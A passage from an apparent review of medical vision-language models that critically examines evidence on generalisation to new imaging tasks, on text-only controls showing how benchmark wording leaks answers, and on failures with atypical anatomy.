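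The strongest evidence for positive transfer comes from Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization of Multimodal LLMs for Medical Imaging*. They trained LLaVA, a general vision-language model, on each of 25 medical datasets separately and on all of them together. The jointly trained model did better on all 25 datasets. Some of the gains were very large, including one from 28% to 93%.

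Some of that gain probably comes from longer training. Each dataset had 3,000 training images, which the models went through five times in batches of 32, so a model trained on one dataset took about 470 steps. The model trained on all 25 took about 11,700. Several of the single-task models were still close to guessing, so they may have needed more training. A fairer test would give them the same number of steps as the combined model.

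### Tuberculosis on 138 X-rays

Med-PaLM M's best-known result on generalisation concerns tuberculosis, which its developers had never trained it to label. Tu and colleagues tested it on 138 chest X-rays from Montgomery County in the United States, 80 normal and 58 showing tuberculosis. The prompt asked for a yes or no and included one worked example without an image.

The largest model classified 121 of the 138 test images correctly (87.68%), and the smallest did almost as well (86.96%). The team compared this with 92.60% for a specialist system from *Ensemble of EfficientNets for the Diagnosis of Tuberculosis* (Oloko-Oba and Viriri, 2021), which fine-tuned image classifiers on X-rays from Montgomery County and from Shenzhen in China. The specialist system was trained on the same Montgomery collection, so its score and the other models' scores probably come from different sets of test images.

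Med-PaLM M's accuracy was 87.68%, with a 95% interval of about 81% to 92%. Always answering "normal" would be right on 80 of the 138 cases, or 58%, so the model clearly learned something relevant. But accuracy doesn't distinguish missed cases from false alarms, a difference that matters greatly in a screening tool. If all 17 of the model's errors were missed cases, it found only 41 of the 58 patients with tuberculosis, a sensitivity of 71%. If all 17 were false alarms, it found every patient with tuberculosis but wrongly flagged 17 of the 80 healthy ones.

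The test was also easier than its name suggests. Every patient in it had either tuberculosis or a normal X-ray, so a model could score well by detecting any abnormality. Med-PaLM M's training had included this task on many chest X-rays from another US hospital. The test would need to include patients with pneumonia, lung cancer or old scars to show that the model recognises tuberculosis in particular. When the team asked the model to explain its reasoning on these X-rays, the prompt used the question "Is it a normal chest x-ray?" instead of the one about tuberculosis.

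Tu and colleagues also tested generalisation by giving the model front and side views of the same chest, although it had trained only on single images. The 84-billion-weight model scored 50.5% for the 14 findings, close to its 53.6% on single images, but the two scores come from different sets of patients. Without a single-image score for the patients who had two views, it is impossible to know whether the model used the second image.

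The team's claims became more modest when the work appeared in a journal. The 2023 abstract mentions generalisation to new medical concepts and tasks, and positive transfer between tasks. The abstract of the journal version, *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (Driess, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), omits both and adds that considerable work remains to understand whether generalisation across types of data is possible.

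### How far a new task is from the training

Whether a model can do a new task depends heavily on what the task shares with its training. To measure this, Cai and colleagues described each of 106 medical datasets by image type, body part and task. They then trained LLaVA on two datasets that each shared a property with a third, and tested it on the third.

In one experiment, a model was trained on X-rays of bones and CT scans of the brain, then tested on X-rays of the brain. Its training data included X-rays and brain images, but no X-rays of the brain. This training raised its accuracy from 49% to 91%, while training on the same number of unrelated images left it at 49%. The ability to recombine familiar elements is called compositional generalisation, and it is close to what was hoped for in the 2023 proposal for generalist medical AI.

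Training carried over in 37 of 43 such combinations, though Cai and colleagues counted a gain of a single point as a success. The failures are hard to explain only by how much the training images differed from the new ones. Training on lung X-rays and brain CT scans raised accuracy on brain X-rays from 49% to 81% for one task. For another task, the same kinds of images raised it to only 52%, no better than training on unrelated images.

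*CrossMed* (Singh, Ujjain and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to 20,200 questions about chest X-rays, brain MRI and lung CT. Two general models averaged 83.2% when their training shared two of the three properties with the test, and 48.7% when it shared at most one. Many of the questions have four options, but only "yes" and "no" fit, so 48.7% may be no better than guessing. An ordinary image classifier with no language model fell from 70.3% to the same 48.7%.

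The models scored 58.1% when their training shared nothing with the test, almost ten points higher than when it shared a little. If overlap were what mattered, the score should have been lower. Singh and colleagues present the result as a sign of robust reasoning, but with only five combinations of image, body part and task in the benchmark, the particular datasets in each test may matter more than the amount of overlap.

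These three properties give a rough idea of how close a new task is to a model's training. The tuberculosis test is very close to Med-PaLM M's training, since it used the same type of image and the same part of the body, and involved looking for an abnormality. An unfamiliar type of scan is further away. The three properties don't account for differences between hospitals and scanners, the number of images in the prompt, or skills such as comparing a scan with last year's.

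### A model that learned from routine brain scans

Training on a broad range of ordinary hospital data might let a model handle more tasks. Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* with NeuroVFM, an image encoder for brain scans. They trained it on scans from two decades of routine care at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, without selecting for particular diseases. The collection holds 566,915 CT and MRI examinations with 5.24 million three-dimensional images.

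NeuroVFM's training uses no diagnoses or reports. It hides most of a scan, and the encoder uses the visible part to predict the list of numbers that a slowly updated copy of itself computes for the hidden region. Predicting these numbers instead of the missing pixels rewards the encoder for capturing anatomy and disease rather than noise in the image.

The team then froze the encoder and trained small classifiers on its output for 156 diagnoses, 82 on CT and 74 on MRI. On more than 50,000 examinations from the following year, the average AUC was 92.7 for CT and 92.5 for MRI. NeuroVFM needed at least 31% fewer positive CT examples than the other encoders to reach the same performance. These results are evidence that one encoder can support many diagnoses, but not that the model can do a task without training, since each diagnosis still needed labels.

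On these diagnoses, NeuroVFM led DINOv3, an encoder trained on 1.7 billion everyday images, by only 2.2 points. The differences were larger when the task changed. When researchers applied classifiers trained on CT directly to MRI for nine diagnoses, NeuroVFM's AUC fell by less than 5 points, and DINOv3's fell further on eight of the nine. In a test on Alzheimer's disease, NeuroVFM classifiers trained on one collection of MRI scans reached an AUC of 93.5 on an outside collection, compared with 76.2 for classifiers using an encoder trained on radiology reports from the same hospitals. The report-trained encoder had been less than a point behind NeuroVFM on the 156 diagnoses, and it beat NeuroVFM on most tasks in a small CT benchmark called CQ500. Encoders with similar scores on familiar tasks therefore differed widely on new ones, with NeuroVFM sometimes ahead and sometimes behind.

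Kondepudi and colleagues also connected NeuroVFM to a language model that writes findings, and ran it for a week in January 2026 on every head and neck scan in the health system, without doctors acting on the results. Of 1,155 patients, 155 had a critical finding such as a haemorrhage, and the system missed 21 of them, a sensitivity of 86.5%. In all 21 cases, the generated report left out the finding. A parallel system that used GPT-5 to write the findings had a balanced accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 92.6% for the first system.

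In November 2026, members of the same group described Neuro-VL, a successor that answers questions about a whole examination (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*). They trained it on more than 900,000 examinations from Michigan and compared it with other models on 31,975 multiple-choice and yes/no questions, using Michigan scans and 24 public datasets. Neuro-VL beat NeuroVFM in all 17 combinations of task and dataset group, and GPT-5.4 in 16 of them. Its average lead over GPT-5.4 was 15.9 points.

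The comparison has some limits. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and much stronger models have followed. GPT-5 models wrote both Neuro-VL's training questions and many of the test questions, so Neuro-VL had trained on questions similar in style to those in the test. NeuroVFM writes findings but cannot answer questions, so GPT-5.4 had to answer them from NeuroVFM's findings.

Even with so much data on one organ, Neuro-VL also needed further training to compare scans over time and to resist false assumptions in a question. The developers trained it on another 230,000 examples to compare a patient's current scan with an earlier one. It then judged the course of a disease correctly in 96.9% of cases, compared with 86.5% for GPT-5.4, and its performance on single examinations stayed about the same. Early versions also tended to agree with false assumptions, such as a tumour that was not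 there, so the team added examples that corrected them. After that, a wrong diagnosis in the prompt reduced Neuro-VL's success from 95.1% to 90.2%, while GPT-5.4's fell from 99.6% to 44.5%.

### Do these two scans line up?

General frontier models may be the best candidates for tasks they weren't trained on. Callaghan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in October in *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning*, using a job that trained staff do by eye. Researchers often lay a patient's PET scan, which shows activity or deposits in the brain, over an MRI scan, which shows the brain's structure. Software aligns the two scans, and someone has to check the alignment.

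The team took 52 correctly aligned pairs of PET and MRI scans and made a misaligned version of each by shifting the PET scan a few millimetres or rotating it a few degrees. Half of the resulting 104 cases were misaligned, so guessing would score 50%. They showed the images either as a see-through overlay or with outlines from the MRI drawn on the PET scan. Some prompts included no examples, and others included one aligned and one misaligned pair as examples.

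| Accuracy (%) | Outlines, no examples | Outlines, two examples | Overlay, no examples | Overlay, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 57.7 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 88.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 59.0 | 71.2 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 50.0 | 54.8 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 58.7 | 73.1 | 75.0 | 85.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 75.0 | 79.8 | 72.1 | 89.0 |
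| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 74.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 97.1 |
| MedGemma 1.5, 4 billion weights | 50.0 | 53.8 | 50.0 | 52.9 |

Only the newest models did well in most settings. On outlines without examples, GPT-5.6 Sol performed at chance, and two months later GPT-6 Astra reached 74.0%. This is real progress on a task that was probably rare or absent in these models' training data, although outsiders cannot check that data. In that setting, GPT-6 Astra recognised every aligned pair but only 25 of the 52 misaligned ones, mostly those with large shifts. MedGemma, the only medical model in the table, answered "aligned" every time when it had no examples.

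Callaghan and colleagues then fine-tuned MedGemma and a small image classifier, ResNet-18, on up to 2,143 examinations in the outline format. Both scored above 98% on that task, compared with GPT-6 Astra's best of 87.5%. When the format stayed the same but a different pair of MRI scans replaced the MRI and PET scans, both models still did reasonably well, though they did worse the more data they had trained on. When the original MRI and PET scans were shown as an overlay, MedGemma fell back to chance, answering "aligned" every time.

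To a person, adding drawn outlines is a smaller change than switching to another type of scan, because the patients, scans and question stay the same. For the fine-tuned MedGemma, however, the outlines mattered more than the type of scan. How far a new task is from the training data therefore depends on what the model has learned to rely on, which a doctor cannot judge by comparing the two tasks. Success on a new task shows that the model could detect the relevant sign in that format and connect it to that question, but the next task may change the sign, the format or the question.

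The order of the frontier models' scores also changed on real errors. The researchers collected 30 cases in which alignment software had failed and 10 in which it had worked. With outlines and no examples, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 37 of the 40 right, Claude Fable 5.1 got 34 and GPT-6 Astra got 32. Gemini had scored lowest of the three on artificial errors in the same format, with 68.3%. Forty cases are too few to rank the models, and always answering "misaligned" would have got 30 of them right. But a laboratory that had chosen its model by its score on the artificial errors would have passed over the one that did best on the real cases.

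## Do high benchmark scores show that a model reads the image?

In the brain-scan test, MedGemma got half the cases right by answering "aligned" every time. The researchers could immediately tell that this score didn't show the model was reading the scans, because half the pairs were misaligned and every case used the same question. Most medical benchmarks ask a different question about each image, and a model can often guess the answer from the question's wording. Researchers measure this with a text-only control, in which the model answers the same questions without the images.

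### How the words give away the answer

The simplest way for a model to score well without reading the image is to give the most common answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, used one set of 452 yes/no questions in which every finding was present, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 100%. The question can also suggest the answer. If it describes a tall 20-year-old man with sudden chest pain and breathlessness, "pneumothorax" is a good guess without the X-ray.

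Answer options also add clues. In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) moved the correct option to different positions in multiple-choice questions about medical images. One small model was 10.5 points more accurate when the correct option came first than when it came last, and an older model was 7.3 points more accurate when it came last. For a model with 32 billion weights, position made almost no difference. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes how Bedi and colleagues (2025) rewrote medical exam questions so that the correct answer became "none of the other answers". The reasoning needed was the same, but some leading models lost more than a third of their accuracy.

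A model may also have been trained on the test itself. The images in VQA-RAD, the radiology question set, come from a free online database, and the questions have been public since 2018. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were significantly more accurate when the prompt mentioned a dataset's name, which suggests that the models had learned the dataset's patterns or some of its answers in pre-training. VQA-RAD's training and test sets also overlap, which is a separate problem.

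Nourbakhsh and colleagues estimated how much of the answer a model can get from the text alone. They trained a linear probe on each of two general models, using up to 1,000 labelled questions. Then they retrained each probe twice, once with a black image for every question and once with an image from a different question.

| Accuracy (%) | Correct image | Black image | Mismatched image |
|---|---|---|---|
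| Llama 3.2 Vision, SLAKE questions | 82.4 | 67.2 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, VQA-RAD questions | 76.0 | 68.4 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, SLAKE questions | 84.1 | 67.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, VQA-RAD questions | 75.3 | 68.4 | 69.1 |

Both sets cover radiology images, and most of their questions are effectively a choice between two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Probes given only the words scored about 67%, and adding the correct image raised that by 7 to 16 points. A probe trained on 1,000 answers from the same dataset can learn which answers are common, so a model without that training would probably score lower from the words alone.

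### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues measure a benchmark's weakness with the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

If a model gets 60% of the questions right without the images and 75% with them, its mirage score is 60 / 75 = 0.8. The images added 15 points.

Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models from 2025 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. The prompts asked about an image as though it were attached. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks and was towards the top of that range on the medical ones. They report that every model kept more than half of its score on every benchmark (a mirage score above 0.5).

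Their own counts do not fully support that claim. The scores below are their counts of the questions that three of the models answered correctly without images, divided by the size of each benchmark. Questions in both benchmarks have five answer options. MedXpertQA-MM covers diagnosis, treatment and basic science, and MicroVQA covers microscope images.

| | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Mirage score |
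|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 0.67 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 0.75 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 0.49 |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 0.71 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 0.71 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 0.47 |

On both benchmarks, adding the images raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by slightly more than it had scored on the text alone. The counts may come from a different run than the headline result. Either way, the model that scored highest with images scored lowest without them, so its lead came from the images.

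The mirage score also does not account for guessing. On yes/no questions, a model that reads every image perfectly would score 100% with images and about 50% without them, for a mirage score of 0.5. Subtracting the guessing rate from both accuracies corrects for this. If a model scores 60% without images and 75% with them, its corrected score is (60 − 50) / (75 − 50) = 0.4 for yes/no questions and (60 − 20) / (75 − 20) = 0.73 for questions with five options. All 430 VQA-RAD questions in the study were yes/no, so a high mirage score there is less alarming than the same score on MicroVQA.

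Even a corrected score mostly reflects the benchmark. If the text of the questions gives away 60% of the answers, a model that can read every image will score 100% with the images and 60% without them, although it never needed the clues in the text. A high score without images therefore shows that the benchmark is poor evidence of image reading, but not that the model ignored the images when it had them.

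### Training a model to guess

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about chest X-rays without seeing them. They removed the images from ReXVQA's training set of more than 570,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion weights on the remaining text. On a private test set, this model beat every frontier model they compared it with and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. It also wrote explanations that sounded as though it had examined the X-ray.

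The base model came out a year before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. It probably learned regularities in how the questions and options were written. The frontier models had no such training on ReXVQA, so the result does not show that they scored well in the same way. But a developer who fine-tunes a vision-language model on this dataset and then reports that it beats radiologists has shown very little about the model's ability to read X-rays.

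Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning benchmarks by deleting every question that any of the compared models gets right without images. This removed 74% of the questions in MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of those in MicroVQA. GPT-5.1's score fell from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA. Gemini 3 Pro stayed in first place on both.

The method deletes too many questions. With five options, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, so these would be deleted even if the wording held no clues. The method also keeps questions whose wording misleads the models, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The team recommends using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning and warns against treating them as absolute measures.

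### Describing images that are not there

A model asked about a missing image should point out that it is missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, such as one asking what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, and sent them to frontier models without any image. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. When the team added instructions like those evaluators commonly use, most of the models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers call this a mirage, to distinguish it from a hallucination about an image the model has received.

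In medicine, the invented findings leaned towards disease. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from five kinds of image, including a brain MRI and a photograph of skin, 200 times each without supplying the image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but the model named a disease more often overall. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, the model could respond with a confident diagnosis of cancer.

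The wording of the control affects its result. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt implied that an image was present. Asadi and colleagues think the model picks up hidden patterns only when it answers as if it had an image, although they did not examine how it works internally. Whatever the cause, a benchmark developer who screens out guessable questions by asking a model to guess will miss some of them.

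### Stress tests of GPT-5 and its rivals

On 26 June 2026, the cardiologist Eric Topol announced that *Nature Medicine* had published stress tests that he and his colleagues ran on frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Topol (2026) concluded that the models were not ready, citing faulty reasoning and inappropriate shortcuts. The scores below come from the team's preprint.

The researchers first removed the images from two sets of journal quiz questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 questions from *JAMA*, and from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*). Clinicians who rated the benchmarks had judged the *JAMA* questions mostly solvable from the text, while the *NEJM* questions required a lot of both reasoning and image reading. GPT-5 scored similarly on the two sets when it had the images, but only the *NEJM*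 set tests image reading heavily.

The team then picked 175 *NEJM* questions that a person could not answer without the image. Each has five options, so guessing would score 20%.

| Accuracy on 175 questions (%) | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 |

Without the images, GPT-4o answered 6 of 175 questions correctly (3.4%). It scored below chance because it often declined to choose an option, and the team counted refusals as wrong. A doctor would want a model to refuse here, so GPT-4o behaved best on the text-only test despite its low score. Its mirage score would be 0.07, which looks excellent, but it also scored lowest of the five models when given the images. Readers need the refusal rate to interpret a text-only score.

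The other four models scored well above chance on questions that people had chosen because the text alone was not enough to answer them. To find out how the models did this, the team replaced the wrong answer options one at a time.

| GPT-5, accuracy (%) | Original options | One replaced | Two replaced | Three replaced | All four replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without images | 37.7 | 33.1 | 29.2 | 24.3 | 20.0 |
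| With images | 66.3 | 69.7 | 73.7 | 86.3 | 90.9 |

Without images, GPT-5's score fell to exactly the guessing rate once all the original wrong options were replaced. Its above-chance score without images therefore depended on the particular set of options, perhaps because the model had seen the quiz in pre-training or because the correct answer stands out among the original choices. The second row shows that GPT-5 used the images, which raised its score with the new options by 71 points to 90.9%. The replacement options were probably easy to rule out, so this score overstates how well it reads difficult images.

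Other changes had smaller effects. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score without images from 37.7% to 32.0% and raised its score with images from 66.3% to 70.9%, a difference of at most ten questions in each case. Replacing one wrong option with the word "unknown" raised its score without images to 42.9%. The team suggests that models eliminate options by pattern. Better odds of guessing may be enough to explain the gain, since ruling out "unknown" leaves four options and raises the chance of a correct guess from 20% to 25%.

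In the hardest test, the researchers kept the question and its options but swapped the image for one that supports a different option. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%. A model that relied only on the image should have scored nearly as well after the swap, while one that relied only on memorised answers would have scored close to zero, because those answers were now wrong. GPT-5 chose the option that the new image supports about half the time, so it was using both the image and something else.

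The models' written explanations did not help show whether a model had read the image. The team found explanations that justified correct answers with features that were not in the image, and others in which further reasoning made a misreading worse. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on VQA-RAD and the *NEJM* questions for every model except o4-mini.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

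Removing an image changes the task, since the model may refuse or guess, but swapping in another patient's image keeps the task the same. Lotfinia and colleagues used this swap in June 2026 to test eight open models on 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. Five receive the X-ray and the question. Two are language models that receive only the question, as text-only controls. The last is an image-only reference, with a linear probe for each finding, and never receives the question's words.

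The stronger text-only control, a version of MedGemma, scored 55.3% on all the questions without seeing the X-rays. The multimodal models Gemma 4 (68.8%), Qwen3-VL (65.0%) and MedGemma 1.5 (58.2%) scored higher. LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral Small 4 (46.6%) scored lower than the control, even though they were given the X-rays. The image-only reference could answer only the 1,852 questions about whether a finding is present. It scored 72.2% on those, compared with 57.5% for the control.

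The control's score reflects little medical knowledge. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings, and always answering "yes" to them would have scored 59.5%. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where every finding was present, 4.5 points above Gemma 4, but only 46.4% on 1,400 questions with a near-even mix of answers. It declined to answer 251 questions and asked for the image instead. If these and its other non-answers count as wrong, its overall score falls to 49.8%, below the 52.0% for always answering "no".

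For the swap test, the team replaced each X-ray twice, once with an X-ray for which the question had the same answer and once with one for which it had the opposite answer, both from other patients. A model that correctly reports a pneumothorax should still answer "yes" for another patient with a pneumothorax and switch to "no" for a patient without one. The score is the percentage of correct answers that changed after the opposite-answer swap minus the percentage that changed after the same-answer swap. A model that reads X-rays perfectly would score 100 points, and a model that always gives the same answer would score 0.

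| | Accuracy, all questions (%) | Answers changed, same finding (%) | Answers changed, opposite finding (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26 billion weights | 68.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5, 4 billion weights | 58.2 | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion weights | 65.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Small 4, 119 billion weights | 46.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
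| LLaVA-Med, 7 billion weights | 47.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Image-only reference | 72.2 (findings only) | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

The swap reveals differences between models that accuracy misses. LLaVA-Med and Mistral Small 4 have nearly the same accuracy, but LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything, while Mistral Small 4 changed some answers in ways unrelated to the finding. MedGemma 1.5 responded to the finding about as well as Gemma 4, which was 10.6 points more accurate. Accuracy alone might suggest that MedGemma 1.5 barely uses the image, because it beat the text-only control by only 2.9 points.

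Lotfinia and colleagues stress that the models kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray contradicted them. But the image-only reference, which receives no words, also kept 40.5% of its answers. Much of the failure to switch is therefore probably due to weak image reading and to errors in the labels, which come from radiology reports, rather than to the models relying on the words.

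The team also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma 1.5's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma 4's and 17.5% of Qwen3-VL's, more than a same-sized black box elsewhere in the image did. The models were no more confident in the answers that depended on the marked region than in the others. The image-only reference changed only 6.3% of its answers, so a model can use the image without relying on the spot where a radiologist would look. It may use signs elsewhere in the chest, or features of the scan that tend to accompany illness.

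Gemma 4 sensibly declined every question about a finding when there was no X-ray, and when given a photograph of a cat, it usually replied that there was no chest to assess. Qwen3-VL answered anyway and kept 64.3% of its correct answers.

The groupings did not change when the team repeated the test on CheXpert. In a separate comparison, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0% on a balanced set of 200 cases, and the models scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. All of these models are small enough for a hospital to run itself, and the results provide little evidence about how larger commercial models would perform.

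### Captions with one wrong term

*Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) uses a simpler test. A model gets an image and two captions that differ in one medical term, and has to pick the correct caption. For example, one caption might call a chest X-ray a plain X-ray, and the other might call it an arteriogram, an image of blood vessels. The test has 65,464 such pairs, and guessing would score 50%.

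Four medical models scored between 49.7% and 61.8%. LLaVA-Med's score of 54.3% counts only the 48.4% of tests in which it followed the instruction to name one of the two captions. Three versions fine-tuned to fix this scored between 60.2% and 69.7%. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

The software chose the wrong terms at random from the same category, so many of the wrong captions are nonsense that a good language model might reject without the image. Limanond and colleagues argue against this possibility because LLaVA-Med would then have scored close to 100%, but LLaVA-Med is a weak model that often failed to follow the instructions. They did not run a text-only control with a strong language model, which would have shown whether the image was needed. Without one, a high score on this benchmark from a newer model would be hard to interpret.

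### Newer models and patients' own photographs

All these studies can be criticized for testing old models. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by the time *Nature Medicine* published the stress tests of GPT-5, and *Mirage* tested models from 2025. The criticism has some force, since Gemini 3 Pro gained far more from images than Gemini 2.5 Pro did on the same questions. But newer models still described images they had not been given, and Asadi and colleagues found that the average rate of this error could be higher in the latest version of a model than in earlier ones.

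*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in July, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on real online consultations. Its 5,620 cases come from a Chinese internet hospital, and each includes at least one image the patient uploaded. The model has to write the doctor's next message. A language model then scores the message against a list of criteria for that case, with positive points for good advice and negative points for errors such as unsafe recommendations. If a message earns 13 of 20 possible points and loses 5 for an error, its score is (13 − 5) / 20 = 40%.

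Without images, the frontier models scored between 23.2% and 35.1%. Adding images raised their scores by 14 to 20 points, nearly doubling some of them. The three medical models that accept images gained less than 6 points. Zhou and colleagues infer that medical models are optimised mainly for reasoning about text. The smaller gain could also be because those models learned largely from hospital scans and English text, whereas these cases involve phone pictures and Chinese conversations.

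The gain is good evidence that frontier models use images when they matter, partly because free-text questions give fewer clues than multiple-choice ones. Zhou and colleagues kept only cases in which a good reply needed the images, so the size of the gain is partly a result of that selection. It is less clear what kind of reading the gain reflects. The uploads include laboratory reports and prescriptions as well as photographs of skin and of scans on a screen. A model that can read printed numbers would do better with a laboratory report even if it could not interpret an X-ray, and Zhou and colleagues do not report the gain separately for each kind of image.

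The frontier models did slightly worse than the hospital's doctors, mainly because they met more of the negative criteria. On 200 of the cases, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.7% and the doctors' original replies scored 50.3%. Doctors with plenty of time and reference materials scored 60.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the marking criteria, which doctors then revised, so the criteria may have favoured its style of answer.

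The October brain-scan study provides the best evidence about the newest models because a model using only the text could not score above 50%. GPT-6 Astra's best result there, 97.1%, must therefore have depended on the images. But a text-only control could not have shown how much worse the same model did when the format changed.

An emergency department could build the same protection into a test of its pneumothorax tool. If it asks the same question about every X-ray and uses equal numbers of patients with and without a pneumothorax, a model that ignores the image will score 50%. The protection weakens when the prompt also includes the patient's history. Doctors use the history too, so a correct answer that depends on it is legitimate, but the department still needs to know how much the X-ray adds. It could estimate this by comparing scores with and without the X-ray. Swapping X-rays between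 patients is harder to interpret here, because it creates cases where the history and image disagree, and a careful radiologist might hesitate over those too.

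## How do these models fail on unusual patients and unasked questions?

The emergency department could test its tool on a balanced set of X-rays with one fixed question to measure how well it finds a pneumothorax in ordinary patients. The test would reveal little about how the tool handles patients with unusual anatomy or a second problem that nobody asked the model about. Such cases are too rare to change an average score much, but a mistake in one can change a patient's treatment.

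### Rare anatomy

About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys join at their lower ends. About one in 10,000 has situs inversus, in which the organs are a mirror image of the usual arrangement. Each variant is uncommon, but there are so many that a large hospital will regularly see patients with one.

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (December 2025) is a benchmark that pairs 100 images of atypical anatomy with 100 typical images of the same body parts. It includes photographs, X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI. The 34 questions are simple, such as how many kidneys the image shows or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. The right answer for an atypical image always differs from the textbook answer, so a model that gave the textbook answer regardless of the image would score close to 100% on typical anatomy and zero on atypical anatomy.

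The 25 models, nearly all from 2025, averaged 71% on typical images and 28% on atypical ones. Three medical students answered the same questions.

| Share of images (%) | Typical anatomy, correct | Atypical anatomy, correct | Atypical anatomy, textbook answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2 | 83.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 79.9 | 43.9 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 43.9 | 37.0 | 41.2 |
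| MedGemma, 4 billion weights | 69.9 | 33.0 | 44.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1 | 26.0 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9 | 25.0 | 71.0 |

Most of the models' errors on atypical anatomy were textbook answers. GPT-5 was wrong on 56.1% of the atypical images and gave the textbook answer on 49.1%, which accounts for almost nine in ten of its mistakes. When a patient had one fused kidney, the models answered "two" 96% of the time. When a hand or foot had extra digits, they answered "five" 74% of the time. A hospital that chose its model by the score on typical anatomy would pick Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weaker models on atypical anatomy. Medical training didn't help on atypical images, where MedGemma scored four points lower than Gemma 3, although it scored 26 points higher on typical ones.

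This probably happens partly because nearly all the training text and images show people with two kidneys. "Two" therefore starts out as the most probable next word, and the image has to provide enough evidence to change it. That evidence may also be weak. In two open models, the image encoder's output for an atypical image was often very close to its output for a typical one. The researchers compared averages over the whole image, which may have blurred small details, so they don't claim to have located the fault.

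An expectation stated in the prompt can strongly steer a model's answer. In one test, the prompt included the atypical answer and a statement that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, with instructions to answer differently only if the image clearly contradicted the supplied answer. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on atypical images but fell from 80% to 42% on typical images, where the supplied answer was wrong. A mistaken line in a referral letter might have the same effect.

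None of the attempted remedies closed the gap:

- **Larger models.** Going from 2 billion to 235 billion weights raised the Qwen3-VL family's accuracy on atypical images from 25.0% to 25.9%.
- **A warning in the prompt.** Mentioning that the image might show rare anatomy added 4 to 14 points for seven of eight models and cost the eighth 6 points.
- **More reasoning.** GPT-5 scored 42.9% on atypical images at its low reasoning setting and 43.0% at its high one.
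- **Permission to be unsure.** Models offered "unsure" as an answer chose it for only 2.5% of the atypical images.

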